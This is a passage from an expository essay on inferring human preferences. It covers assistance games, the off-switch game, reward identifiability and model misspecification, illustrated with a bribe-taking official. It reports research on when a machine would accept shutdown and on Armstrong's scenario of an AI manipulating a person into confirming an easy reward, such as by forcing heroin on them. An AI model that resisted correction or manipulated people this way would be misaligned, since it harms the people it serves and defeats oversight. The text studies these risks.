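| Person teaches | 0.2 | 4.3 |

With 10 features, teaching barely improved the robot's estimate of the weights (the squared error fell from 15.3 to 13.3), yet regret fell by almost three quarters. This is encouraging for Russell because it suggests that a machine can be useful to someone even if it partly misunderstands their motives. But the experiment used programs in place of people, and the teacher knew which inference method the robot used. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), studies a related game in which purely communicative actions can give the best possible results, but also arbitrarily bad ones if the robot interprets them differently from how the person meant them.

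*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how a robot that does not expect to be taught can fail the person it is helping. A person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. With two blocks left, one shape needs both at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. If the robot's prior probability for the first shape is $b$, seeing the person place a block at the side can raise it to at most $2b/(1+b)$, however rational the robot assumes the person to be. When $b$ is below one third, the result stays below one half, so the robot puts the last block on top. A person who wants the first shape therefore has no move that gets it built.

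One solution is a robot that assumes the person has anticipated how a simpler robot would react. If the person places a block at the side, the robot takes it as a signal for the shape that needs two blocks there. In the limit of perfect rationality, the robot is certain of the shape after one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this gives an optimal strategy when every goal has its own signalling action and signalling carries no penalty, but many problems don't meet those conditions.

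The machine learns even less from a bribe, which fits all three motives equally well. But an official who wants help with the school has a reason to reveal his motive, for example by leaving the unpaid bill where the machine can see it. In the model, an official who loves cash has just as much reason to be open, because the machine is on his side and he knows it. In practice, someone committing a crime may well doubt that the machine is on his side.

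### Reasons to ask and to accept correction

Russell's second principle is that the machine doesn't know what people want. This uncertainty changes the machine's behaviour only if it can still learn more from people. Otherwise, it would do just as well by acting on the average reward function.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study the simplest such case. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human, and it doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human lets it proceed. The robot's incentive to wait is

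$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}$$

If the human is perfectly rational, she permits the action exactly when $U$ is positive or zero, and then $\Delta$ is never negative. It is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks that $U$ could be either positive or negative. The robot loses nothing by waiting, because she will stop it only when stopping it is better for her. This result depends on the robot treating her decision as evidence about $U$. If it thought the off switch was pressed at random, it would never do better by waiting.

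Suppose the waiver has ended, the fee is due again, and nobody offers a bribe this month. Applying for the scholarship is worth 1.5 to the official if he wants the schooling paid for and $-0.5$ otherwise. The table uses the probabilities from the earlier observations to compare applying at once with asking him first.

| Refusals during the waiver | Probability of schooling | Apply at once | Ask a perfectly rational official | Ask an official with $\beta=1$ |
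|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 1.47 | 1.48 | 1.21 |

If the official is perfectly rational, the machine always does best to ask him, although after five refusals the advantage of asking is less than 0.01. At $\beta=1$ he sometimes turns down a plan that would help him, and after a single refusal during the waiver the machine applies without asking.

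Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, saying that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Russell, asked after his talk whether one could simply hardwire a machine to obey anyone who tries to switch it off, called it "a terrible idea" and also gave the example of a young child alone in a car. So the machine's willingness to accept correction comes from its uncertainty about the person and its confidence in the person's judgment. That willingness fades as the machine becomes surer of itself, whether or not its certainty is justified.

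Russell told his audience that people are provably better off with a machine designed this way. The theorem behind the claim covers a single decision, with a human who loses nothing by answering and a robot that shares her payoff. Later papers relax some of the original assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) derives the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that it depends on five statistics. It also describes the distributions used in the original paper as typically unrealistic.

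Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, with Russell among them, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In their example an assistant has code for deleting files. It can see whether the code is written for the old or the new version of the user's operating system, and only the user knows which version is running. The four combinations are equally likely:

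| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | $+3$ | $-5$ |
| New system | $-1$ | $+5$ |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best response is to allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average payoff rises to 1.75. The user is perfectly rational in both cases. Garber and colleagues also find cases in which giving the human more information, or the machine less, makes the best machine defer less often. A machine that knows the scholarship rules and works for an official who knows his own family is in much the same position as this assistant.

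### Lee Sedol's losing move

An observer would see Lee Sedol's losing move as an attempt to win only if they knew that he could not calculate all its consequences. Russell said that the machine must "invert through a model of human cognition" that includes our computational limits. He called the model very complicated but said researchers can work on it.

The official's knowledge is limited too, and he may take the bribe only because he has never heard of the scholarship. A machine that allows for his ignorance can look for the option he missed.

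Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thought the missing model of the human did more harm than this. In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), he pointed out that CIRL's human is little more than an agent who knows the reward function. If a machine assumes that people are perfectly rational, and can predict and manipulate them, it can push them into confirming whichever reward function is easiest to maximise. For instance, it might force heroin on someone who then asks for more, and count the request as proof that the person wanted it. Adding concepts such as bias to the model would not help, because the machine could distort those too.

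In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a properly Bayesian machine has no such incentive. In the usual design, the person's values exist before the machine's first action and cause what the person later says, so the machine cannot change the values by changing the words. It also cannot expect to move its own estimate in a direction it chooses. In the first month of the waiver, for example, the official's refusal of a bribe would raise the probability of schooling from 0.333 to 0.576, and accepting one would lower it to 0.155. The average of the two new probabilities, weighted by how likely the machine rates each outcome, is exactly 0.333.

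Another participant, jessicata, worked through the heroin case. Suppose the machine assigns a 40% probability to a person liking heroin, and values giving them the drug at $+5$ if they like it and $-5$ if they don't. Suppose also that, under its model, the person correctly reports whether they like heroin 80% of the time, whether or not they have had it. Giving the drug then has an expected value of $-1$ and yields no extra information, so the machine does not give it.

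Armstrong answered that a machine that assumes people are perfectly rational could explain the behaviour by an odder preference, that the person likes heroin when someone forces it on them. The machine could then predict the request and plan around it. Christiano objected that Armstrong's machine used one model to predict people and another to interpret them, and that nobody had proposed this. Armstrong replied that he had yet to see a decent Bayesian proposal, and Christiano himself doubted that anyone could specify the required model of how preferences produce behaviour.

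The replies rebut the charge as Armstrong first made it. CIRL defines $\theta$ as fixed before play begins, and a machine with one consistent model gains nothing from a forced confession. But the replies assume that the official already has a settled motive when the machine arrives. If years of its help change what he cares about, the model cannot represent that change.

### From a few goals to 10<sup>400</sup>

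For years researchers tested assistance games on tiny problems, usually with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved to a game based on Minecraft, in which a person builds a house block by block and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. The pair gains 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

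Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant hardly helped, because most of its early guesses were wrong and it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks made it slightly more active, but they warn that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant might stop the person from building so it could build instead.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next actions, and a search program uses these predictions to compare possible moves. To train it, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person. Models that only maximised reward built faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. They chose a model that combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions.

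With this simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house, and the person's actions fell from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved only about 4 actions. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They were especially impressed that when a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero would remove the others.

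This is the best evidence so far that a machine can infer a goal from someone's actions and reach it by different actions. The goals were easier to infer than the official's because, during training, the program that predicted the house could check its predictions against the actual plan. Nobody has a similar dataset of officials and their true motives. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it.

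In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), again including Russell, study a human and an assistant who start without a shared code and play the same game many times. The researchers give the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee. Over enough rounds, the pair's average reward reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every such game unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

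In this model, the human's preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when an adversary can choose each new preference in response to earlier rounds.

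## The case that behaviour alone cannot settle what someone wants

In an assistance game, the official wants the machine to understand him and can choose his actions to help it do so. An observer who only watches gets no such help. Suppose the fee is due, the school has not yet waived it, and the observer watches for 1,000 months. The official takes the envelope in 731 of those months and refuses it in 269. This record has the same probability under all three hypotheses, $0.731^{731}\times 0.269^{269}$ or about $10^{-253}$, so it doesn't change the observer's opinion of his motive, just as a hundred bribes didn't. A longer or shorter record wouldn't change it either.

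From the ratio of bribes to refusals, the observer can estimate the net value of taking the envelope at 1 unit, give or take about 0.14. The observer then knows quite precisely how much the official wants to take bribes, but doesn't know why the official wants to.

This is partial identifiability, meaning that several reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. The ambiguity extends well beyond the three motives in the example.

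### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

The reward of zero that troubled Ng and Russell and a reward of 5 units a month whatever the person does both fit any behaviour. Skalse and Abate call a reward function trivial if every policy earns the same total under it.

Ruling out trivial rewards does not help much, because every other reward function has a large family of equivalents. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found this family while working on a different problem. Engineers often speed up a program's learning by adding extra rewards for progress, and badly chosen extras can teach it the wrong behaviour. The safe kind, called potential shaping, gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and changes the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ as follows:

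$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The additions cancel along any path, because entering a state adds its discounted potential and leaving it one step later subtracts the same amount. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy is still the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to keep the best policy the same unless one assumes more about the environment.

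For an engineer this is useful freedom. For an observer it means that a great many reward functions fit whatever the official does. Take two states, one in which he refused the bribe last month and one in which he took it. In either state, taking it now is worth 1 and refusing is worth 0. Let $\gamma=0.9$, and give the state in which he took it a potential of $-10$ and the other a potential of 0. The new rewards are:

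| Last month | Reward for taking the bribe now | Reward for refusing now |
|---|---|---|
| He refused | $1-9=-8$ | $0$ |
| He took it | $1-9+10=2$ | $0+10=10$ |

In both states, refusing gives him 8 more units of reward this month. But taking the bribe gives him 10 more next month, whatever he does then, and 10 units a month away are worth 9 today. Taking it is therefore still better by 1 unit, and at $\beta=1$ he takes it 73.1% of the time. The original rewards describe a man who mildly prefers taking bribes, while the new ones describe a man who suffers badly from every bribe and receives a large compensation a month later. Nobody could tell the two men apart by watching them at the counter.

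### Harmless in one environment, harmful in another

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which reward functions remain possible when an observer knows the person's whole policy and uses the correct behavioural model. If the person is Boltzmann-rational or follows the maximum-causal-entropy model, the observer can determine the reward function up to potential shaping and what Skalse and Abate call $S'$-redistribution.

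$S'$-redistribution arises because a reward can depend on how an action turns out, while the choice depends only on the average over outcomes. Suppose an inspector turns up 10% of the time when the official takes a bribe. His cost of 1 unit in risk and distaste could then come from quite different feelings:

| Source of the cost | Cost if no inspector comes | Cost if one comes | Net value of the bribe at 10% inspections | Net value at 30% inspections |
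|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distaste alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fear of being caught | 0 | 10 | 1 | $-1$ |
| Guilt that being caught would relieve | 2 | $-8$ | 1 | 3 |

At a 10% inspection rate, all three officials behave identically. We can infer even less about the rewards for outcomes that never happen, because they can have any value. This is the original puzzle about schooling, cash and enjoyment in formal terms. While the fee is due, whenever the official takes a bribe, he can also pay the school, so we cannot infer from his behaviour how much he would value a bribe that did nothing for the children.

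An observer learns less from someone who always acts optimally. An official who always takes the bribe reveals that this is his best option, but not by how much. With only one state and two actions, knowing the best action settles the whole ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that with more states or actions it generally does not. If the official could also steal from the petty cash, for example, always taking the bribe would not show whether he prefers stealing to taking nothing. An official who makes mistakes reveals more, because under the Boltzmann formula people make more mistakes between options they value almost equally, so the observer can infer the size of the gaps from how often the mistakes occur.

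Skalse and Abate show that, for the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models, all the reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour rank every policy in the same order in the original environment. The remaining ambiguity therefore does no harm as long as that environment stays the same. A machine that wrongly inferred that the official loves cash would still correctly identify which of his two actions he prefers.

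The guarantee no longer holds once the environment changes. In the inspection table, tripling the inspections leaves the first official's choices unchanged, makes the second refuse 73.1% of the time, and makes the third take the bribe 95.3% of the time. Changing the discount factor can also break the guarantee. A machine that learned the reshaped rewards from the two-state example and then planned with a discount factor of 0.7 would calculate the bribe's value as $-8+7=-1$ and rate refusing as better for the official. The bribe's value is still 1 under the original rewards.

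Skalse and Abate measure such disagreements on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. If the transition probabilities differ from those in the original environment, even in a single state, some pairs of reward functions that fit the behaviour have a disagreement of 1. The same is true for any change in the discount factor, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. Even a tiny change can have this effect, because a potential can be arbitrarily large. If the potential in the two-state example is $-1{,}000$ instead of $-10$, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 changes the value of the bribe from 1 to $-9$.

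These are worst cases. An observer with a prior that favours modest rewards would hardly consider a potential of $-1{,}000$, and observing the official under several sets of conditions also reduces the ambiguity, as the waiver did. But the result matters for Russell's claim, because a machine designed to help honestly has to introduce a new option. The official has two actions until the machine brings a scholarship form, which gives him a third. Whether the form is useful to him depends on his motive, which made no difference to predicting his bribes.

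### When the observer does not know how rational he is

Skalse and Abate's results on partial identifiability assume that the observer has the right behavioural model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the person's wants into behaviour and includes all their biases and blind spots. The observer has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$. They assume the observer knows this policy perfectly, for every situation, so more observation would not help.

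Their first theorem is that, for any reward function and any policy, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

They then adapt a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a machine does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its regret at least half the worst possible. The official's two actions show why. Suppose one action is worth 1 to him and the other $-1$, and the machine cannot tell which is which. If it picks the wrong one for him, he loses 2 units. Tossing a coin loses 1 unit on average, and no other method can guarantee a smaller average loss.

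Armstrong and Mindermann give three explanations that fit any behaviour whatsoever:

- The person is rational and wants to do exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for the action they take in each situation and 0 for every other action.
- The person is anti-rational, always choosing the worst action by their own standards. The reward is $-1$ for the action they take and 0 for every other action.
- The person wants nothing. The reward is 0 everywhere, and the planner produces the behaviour regardless.

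If a sensible explanation of the behaviour combines a planner $p$ with a reward function $R$, the opposite planner with reward function $-R$ fits just as well. In the Boltzmann formula, for example, changing the sign of both $\beta$ and the rewards leaves every probability the same.

This ambiguity is worse than the kind that Skalse and Abate describe, because changing the environment need not remove it. After the waiver, five refusals in a row raised the probability that the official wants the schooling paid for from one third to 0.987. But the official could instead be the opposite of this devoted father, a man who wants his children kept out of school, enjoys the risk of taking bribes, and has a $\beta$ of $-1$. Taking the bribe is worth $-1$ to this man before the waiver and $+1$ after it, so he takes it 73.1% of the time before and refuses it 73.1% of the time after, just as the father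 does. If the observer gives each of the three motives and its opposite an equal prior probability, the father and his opposite each have a probability of 0.493 after the five refusals.

A sensible observer would give the man with the opposite goals a prior probability close to zero. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people make such judgments, but argue that the judgment cannot come from the behaviour, which fits both men equally well. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without a further assumption.

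### An official who regrets it

It is harder to dismiss the opposite signs when someone really does seem to act against his own wishes. Suppose that the official goes home after each bribe and tells his wife that he is ashamed of himself. While the fee is due, at least three explanations predict that he takes the envelope 73.1% of the time:

| Explanation | Net value to him of taking the bribe | How he chooses | What would help him |
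|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to take it | $+1$ | Usually picks the better action ($\beta=1$) | Another way to get what the bribe brings |
| He wants to refuse it | $-1$ | Usually picks the worse action ($\beta=-1$) | Support in refusing |
| He has no preference | 0 | Follows a habit, whatever the rewards | Neither |

What the official tells his wife is also behaviour, so the explanations have to cover it along with the bribes. His shame seems to favour the second row, and Russell allowed for something like it when he said that a machine might help a person resist a bad motive. But perhaps the official is rational throughout and wants both the money and his wife's good opinion. A machine that believed his confession and hid the envelopes would then be working against him.

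Most people would probably conclude that he is sincere at home and weak at the counter. This explanation may well be right, but it is more complicated than any row in the table. It needs a planner that works properly in one place and fails in another, and it has to specify when the planner fails and how badly.

### Why the simplest explanation is not the sensible one

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a habit known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann examine whether this would help infer what someone wants from their behaviour. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

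1. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour also determine it, since running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. The explanation therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. Turning a program for the policy into one of the three empty explanations takes only a few more lines. For "he wants to do exactly what he does", the extra lines give a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy picks. So the empty explanations are among the simplest available.
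3. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite takes two minus signs. The two are therefore about equally simple, and Occam's razor cannot choose between them.

They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the empty ones. A sensible account of a person has to state how large each bias is and where it applies. In one experiment, people were willing to pay different amounts for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would also have to explain, for instance, why this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people have been trying to define rational behaviour for thousands of years without finding a simple rule. This suggests that the problem is difficult, but it hardly proves that no simple rule exists. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity still can't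 distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite.

Three objections to the argument each face a problem. Program length depends on the programming language, so one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, but that would require already knowing the sensible explanation. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the explanation in which the person wants nothing runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three empty explanations, but it doesn't exclude an explanation that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

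### Unlimited data and computing power

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by considering what he calls the easy goal inference problem. A machine with unlimited computing power has a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers this problem wide open, even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

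Christiano argues that if a machine only has to perform as well as an expert, it can copy the expert, and a more accurate model of the expert is always better. To do better than the expert, the machine has to know which parts of the expert's behaviour are mistakes. A machine that copied the official perfectly would take bribes in 73.1% of months. To improve on him, it could eliminate the bribes as lapses of honesty or the refusals as lapses of nerve, and the table of his behaviour does not label either as a mistake. Christiano therefore calls the model of a person's errors "the main affair". Predictive accuracy, the usual test of a model, cannot distinguish a good model of errors from a bad one, because both can predict the same behaviour.

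He also does not expect science to settle what people want. If researchers looked for a principled account of what the human brain is optimising, he thinks the most likely single answer would be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to serve. Cognitive scientists may eventually conclude that the question was not well defined.

Christiano thinks inferring goals is a particularly promising approach to AI safety. It works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their mistakes is roughly right. He doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company. An official's choice of whether to take a bribe looks narrow, since it involves only two actions and a sum of money. But whether taking the bribe is a mistake depends on how he weighs his children, his honesty and his job, and these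 affect much more than one decision.

### What other evidence and assumptions can add

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair. They hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards, which they call normative assumptions, would let a machine infer the rest from enough data. Most replies to the problem make such assumptions, though not always explicitly.

Psychologists can list common ways in which people act against what they want. Evans and colleagues have built programs that infer people's preferences together with their biases, including a tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards. An official with that bias takes a bribe in the afternoon and regrets it in the evening, so the bias explains his shame better than any row in the table does. But his behaviour shows only that he takes the bribe and later disapproves of having done so. Calling his choice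 a bias assumes that the later judgment, rather than the choice, reflects what he wants.

A program could also learn people's biases from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the behavioural model and the reward function in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties. Another idea is that many apparent biases are sensible uses of limited mental effort in the sort of environment where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would treat human goals as roughly what evolution selected for, which they say is certainly wrong.

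The observer could also ask the official. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains how different sources of data can each remove ambiguity that the others leave. Speech is especially useful because the official can describe what he would do in circumstances that have never arisen, such as a month with no fee to pay. But the observer has to assume that the official knows what he wants and has no reason to lie, and both are doubtful when he could go to prison. Even unlimited questioning would not solve Christiano's problem, because his table of everything the person would do after any observation already includes their answer to every possible question.

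Looking inside the person's head would provide information that the table lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were even stronger, and she calls. Perhaps she wants his money and expects to win because of her cards. Or perhaps she wants to charm him by losing, and expects to lose because he seems confident. These motives are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Someone who could read the program she runs would see whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are bad. Similarly, one could check whether the official's decision depends on the school's bill. But this assumes that the observer can tell which part of the program represents the cards and which represents Bob, and a brain has no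 labels like the variable names in a programmer's code.

Economists get unique answers by fixing some values in advance. For example, assuming that refusing the bribe is worth 0 in every state excludes the reshaped rewards in the two-state example, which give the official 10 units for refusing in the month after a bribe. It also excludes all other potential shaping. For refusing to stay at 0 everywhere, each state's potential must equal the discounted average potential of the states that refusing leads to, and with $\gamma$ below 1 this is possible only if every potential is zero. Lee and colleagues ruled out shaping in the same way in their study of fiction readers, by assuming that stopping is worth nothing. The assumption about refusing doesn't separate distaste from fear in the inspection table, though, and it is justified only if refusing really is worth the same in every state.

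Economists also assume that people are rational, which Rawat and Rust describe as the common starting point of economics and IRL. In the Danish car study, Gillingham and colleagues found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would raise more revenue from cars, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and leave most Danes better off. The last finding depends on the assumption of rationality. Suppose that all Danish motorists had the opposite preferences and always chose the option they liked least. They would buy the same cars and drive the same distances under any tax, so the forecasts for revenue and emissions would still hold, but the reform would leave most of them worse off. Although nobody believes that Danish motorists choose this way, data on car sales could not rule it out.

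To avoid some of these difficulties, a commenter on Christiano's essay suggested that a machine that cannot tell what someone prefers could aim to leave them with more control over their own life, even if that sometimes satisfies their preferences less well. For example, the machine might tell the official about the scholarship and let him decide whether to apply. This seems a sensible default, but it needs a definition of control, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that their framework does not yet capture self-determination.

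People infer each other's goals from behaviour all the time, which is perhaps the most natural objection to this argument. Neighbours would often agree about why the official takes bribes, for example. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, a 2007 psychology paper, compared people's judgments about an agent's goals with the predictions of several models. In both of its experiments, the best-matching model allowed the agent's goal to change along the way, so people seem to have a method that a program can approximate. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people agree, but argue that they must therefore share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour, because the impossibility result applies to people as well as machines.

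If so, a machine could perhaps learn those assumptions from human judgments about motives. It would then reach the answers people give, but these may be wrong, and people do not always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller, who asked Americans and Indians to explain the same actions and found systematic differences. Miller attributed them to different cultural ideas of what a person is, not to differences in what the two groups knew.

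## The case that conduct reflects circumstances as much as wants

In every calculation so far, the official could refuse an envelope without losing anything. That is probably unrealistic in a corrupt office. Suppose a new superior takes over the passport office in the month when the school waives the fee. The superior takes a share of every bribe and dismisses anyone who stops collecting them. The official would lose 3 units if he were dismissed.

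Suppose also that the official only ever wanted the schooling paid for. With the fee gone, taking a bribe is worth $-1$ to him, as before, but refusing it is now worth $-3$. Taking it is better by 2 units, and at $\beta=1$ he does so with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}}=0.881$$

He now takes bribes more often than he did when he needed the money.

An observer who knows about the waiver but not about the superior still values refusing at 0. On that assumption, the earlier probabilities of taking a bribe after the waiver still apply, and five bribes in a row leave the schooling hypothesis with a probability of

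$$\frac{0.269^5}{0.269^5+2\times 0.731^5}\approx 0.003$$

| Bribes in a row after the waiver | Schooling, if the observer thinks refusing is free | Schooling, if the observer knows it costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.310 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.265 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 0.144 |

The informed observer learns little from the bribes, because almost anyone would take them under that much pressure. Someone who loves cash would take 98.2% of them. A refusal in the first month would be much better evidence. It would raise the observer's probability for schooling from 0.333 to 0.768, because the father is 6.6 times as likely as either of the other two to risk his job by refusing.

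More data only makes the uninformed observer more confident. The most likely record for a full year is eleven bribes and one refusal, and after seeing it the observer gives schooling a probability of about 0.00002.

A machine that relied on the figure of 0.003 would harm the man it was meant to help. It would value each bribe at about $+0.99$ to him, when the true value is $-1$, so it would help him collect more. If the school brought the fee back, the machine would value the scholarship at $-0.49$ instead of 1.5 and would not apply for it. He needs a transfer to another office or a new superior, but a machine that assumes he takes bribes by free choice has no reason to look for either.

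On this view, the main danger in IRL is that an observer will mistake pressure, missing options or false beliefs for desire. This error is worse than the partial identifiability that Skalse and Abate study, which leaves an observer undecided between several motives, because someone observing the coerced official becomes almost certain of the wrong motive.

### Errors about options, information and plans

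Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe several ways this happens. An observer may assume a person has an option they don't have, such as the loan that no bank would give the official, or may misjudge what the person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk.

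Long-term plans also make it hard to infer what someone wants. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A program with the correct explanation could be right every time, but a small error in its model of her plan could push its accuracy below 99%. Anyone who chose by accuracy would then pick the wrong program, and would discover the mistake only when a short cut to the goal appeared and she took it.

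The waiver test is open to this error. Perhaps the official keeps taking bribes after the waiver because he is saving for university fees due in ten years. Each bribe is then still worth $+1$ to him, but the observer counts each one as evidence that he doesn't care about education. Years of records about one person might reveal the plan, but Steinhardt and Evans point out that most available data consist of short snapshots of many different people, which make individual plans hard to recover.

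They consider the objection that a person's detailed behaviour would show what the boring work was for, so the correct explanation would predict better in practice. They call this reasonable but are not convinced. They note that language modelling researchers expected programs built on grammatical structure to predict the next word best, but simpler programs that ignored grammar did better.

### When the observer has the wrong list of options

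Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study mistakes about the choice set, the options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. The cheaper pack holds more peanuts, but the shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

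The error arises in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which sums over every option in the choice set. The person chooses from one set, $C_H$, but the robot calculates with another, $C_R$.

The scholarship shows the effect of a wrong denominator. In the months when the fee is due and no superior is threatening him, the official has never heard of the scholarship, but the observer assumes that he could apply at any time. Applying would be worth 1.5 to him if he wants the schooling paid for and $-0.5$ otherwise. The observer calculates that he would take the bribe in 33% of months if he wanted the schooling and in 63% if he didn't. The probabilities of refusing differ in the same proportion, so every month without an application divides the odds of schooling against each rival by 1.9, whether he takes the bribe or refuses it. After five months, the probability the observer assigns to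 schooling has fallen from 0.333 to 0.020 because the official didn't apply for a scholarship he didn't know about.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors on four simulated grids, each with a goal in one corner and patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best route in $C_H$, and a robot used $C_R$ to infer how much the person minded lava and delay. They then measured regret, meaning the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the right choice set. They ran 24 trials for each kind of error. The table shows three of these errors.

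| Is the best option really open to the person? | How the two sets overlap | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Each contains something the other lacks | $-0.001$ | 1.2 |
| No, only the robot's set contains it | The robot's set includes all the person's real options | 0.228 | 1.6 |
| No, only the robot's set contains it | Each contains something the other lacks | 2.059 | 24.7 |

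The median regret was 0 for every kind of error, so most mistakes about the choice set did not change what the robot did. The high mean in the last row comes from a few disasters. They happen when the person's choice is the worst item on the robot's list, because the robot then infers that the person wants the opposite of what they want.

The coerced official belongs in the last row. The observer lists two options for him, taking the bribe or refusing it and keeping his job. The second would be best for him, but it isn't possible because he would lose his job if he refused. The list leaves out refusing and losing his job, and each time he takes a bribe, he picks the worse of the two listed options.

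Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should prefer a large $C_R$, since the worst errors can occur only when it omits an option. I don't think this would help the official. If the observer adds "refuse and lose the job" to the list but keeps the option of refusing without penalty, the estimate for schooling is still 0.003 after five bribes. The observer has to delete the penalty-free option, and a rule that favours long lists gives no reason to do so.

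Freedman and colleagues also prove that errors about the choice set cancel out on average if two conditions hold. The person must choose the same thing from the true set as from the set the robot assumes, and each pair of sets must be equally likely with the true and assumed sets swapped. The official fails the first condition, since he would usually refuse if refusing carried no penalty. The researchers acknowledge that they mostly drew the sets at random, whereas real people's blind spots are not random. In one test they gave the simulated person a more lifelike bias, which was to consider only routes that end at the goal. The best such route was long and crossed lava, and the robot's misreading of it led to a regret of 0.666.

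### False beliefs and temptation

Suppose the superior is bluffing and has no power to dismiss anyone. The official believes the threat, so he still takes 88.1% of the bribes. A careful observer who checks the staff rules and finds that refusing carries no penalty will again infer 0.003. To interpret the official's behaviour, the observer needs to know which options the official thinks he has. Telling the official about the bluff may be enough to help him.

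Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), infer from people's behaviour what they believe about how the world works, instead of treating their errors as random noise. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer false beliefs and temptation together with preferences. They model temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay $d$ counts for

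$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

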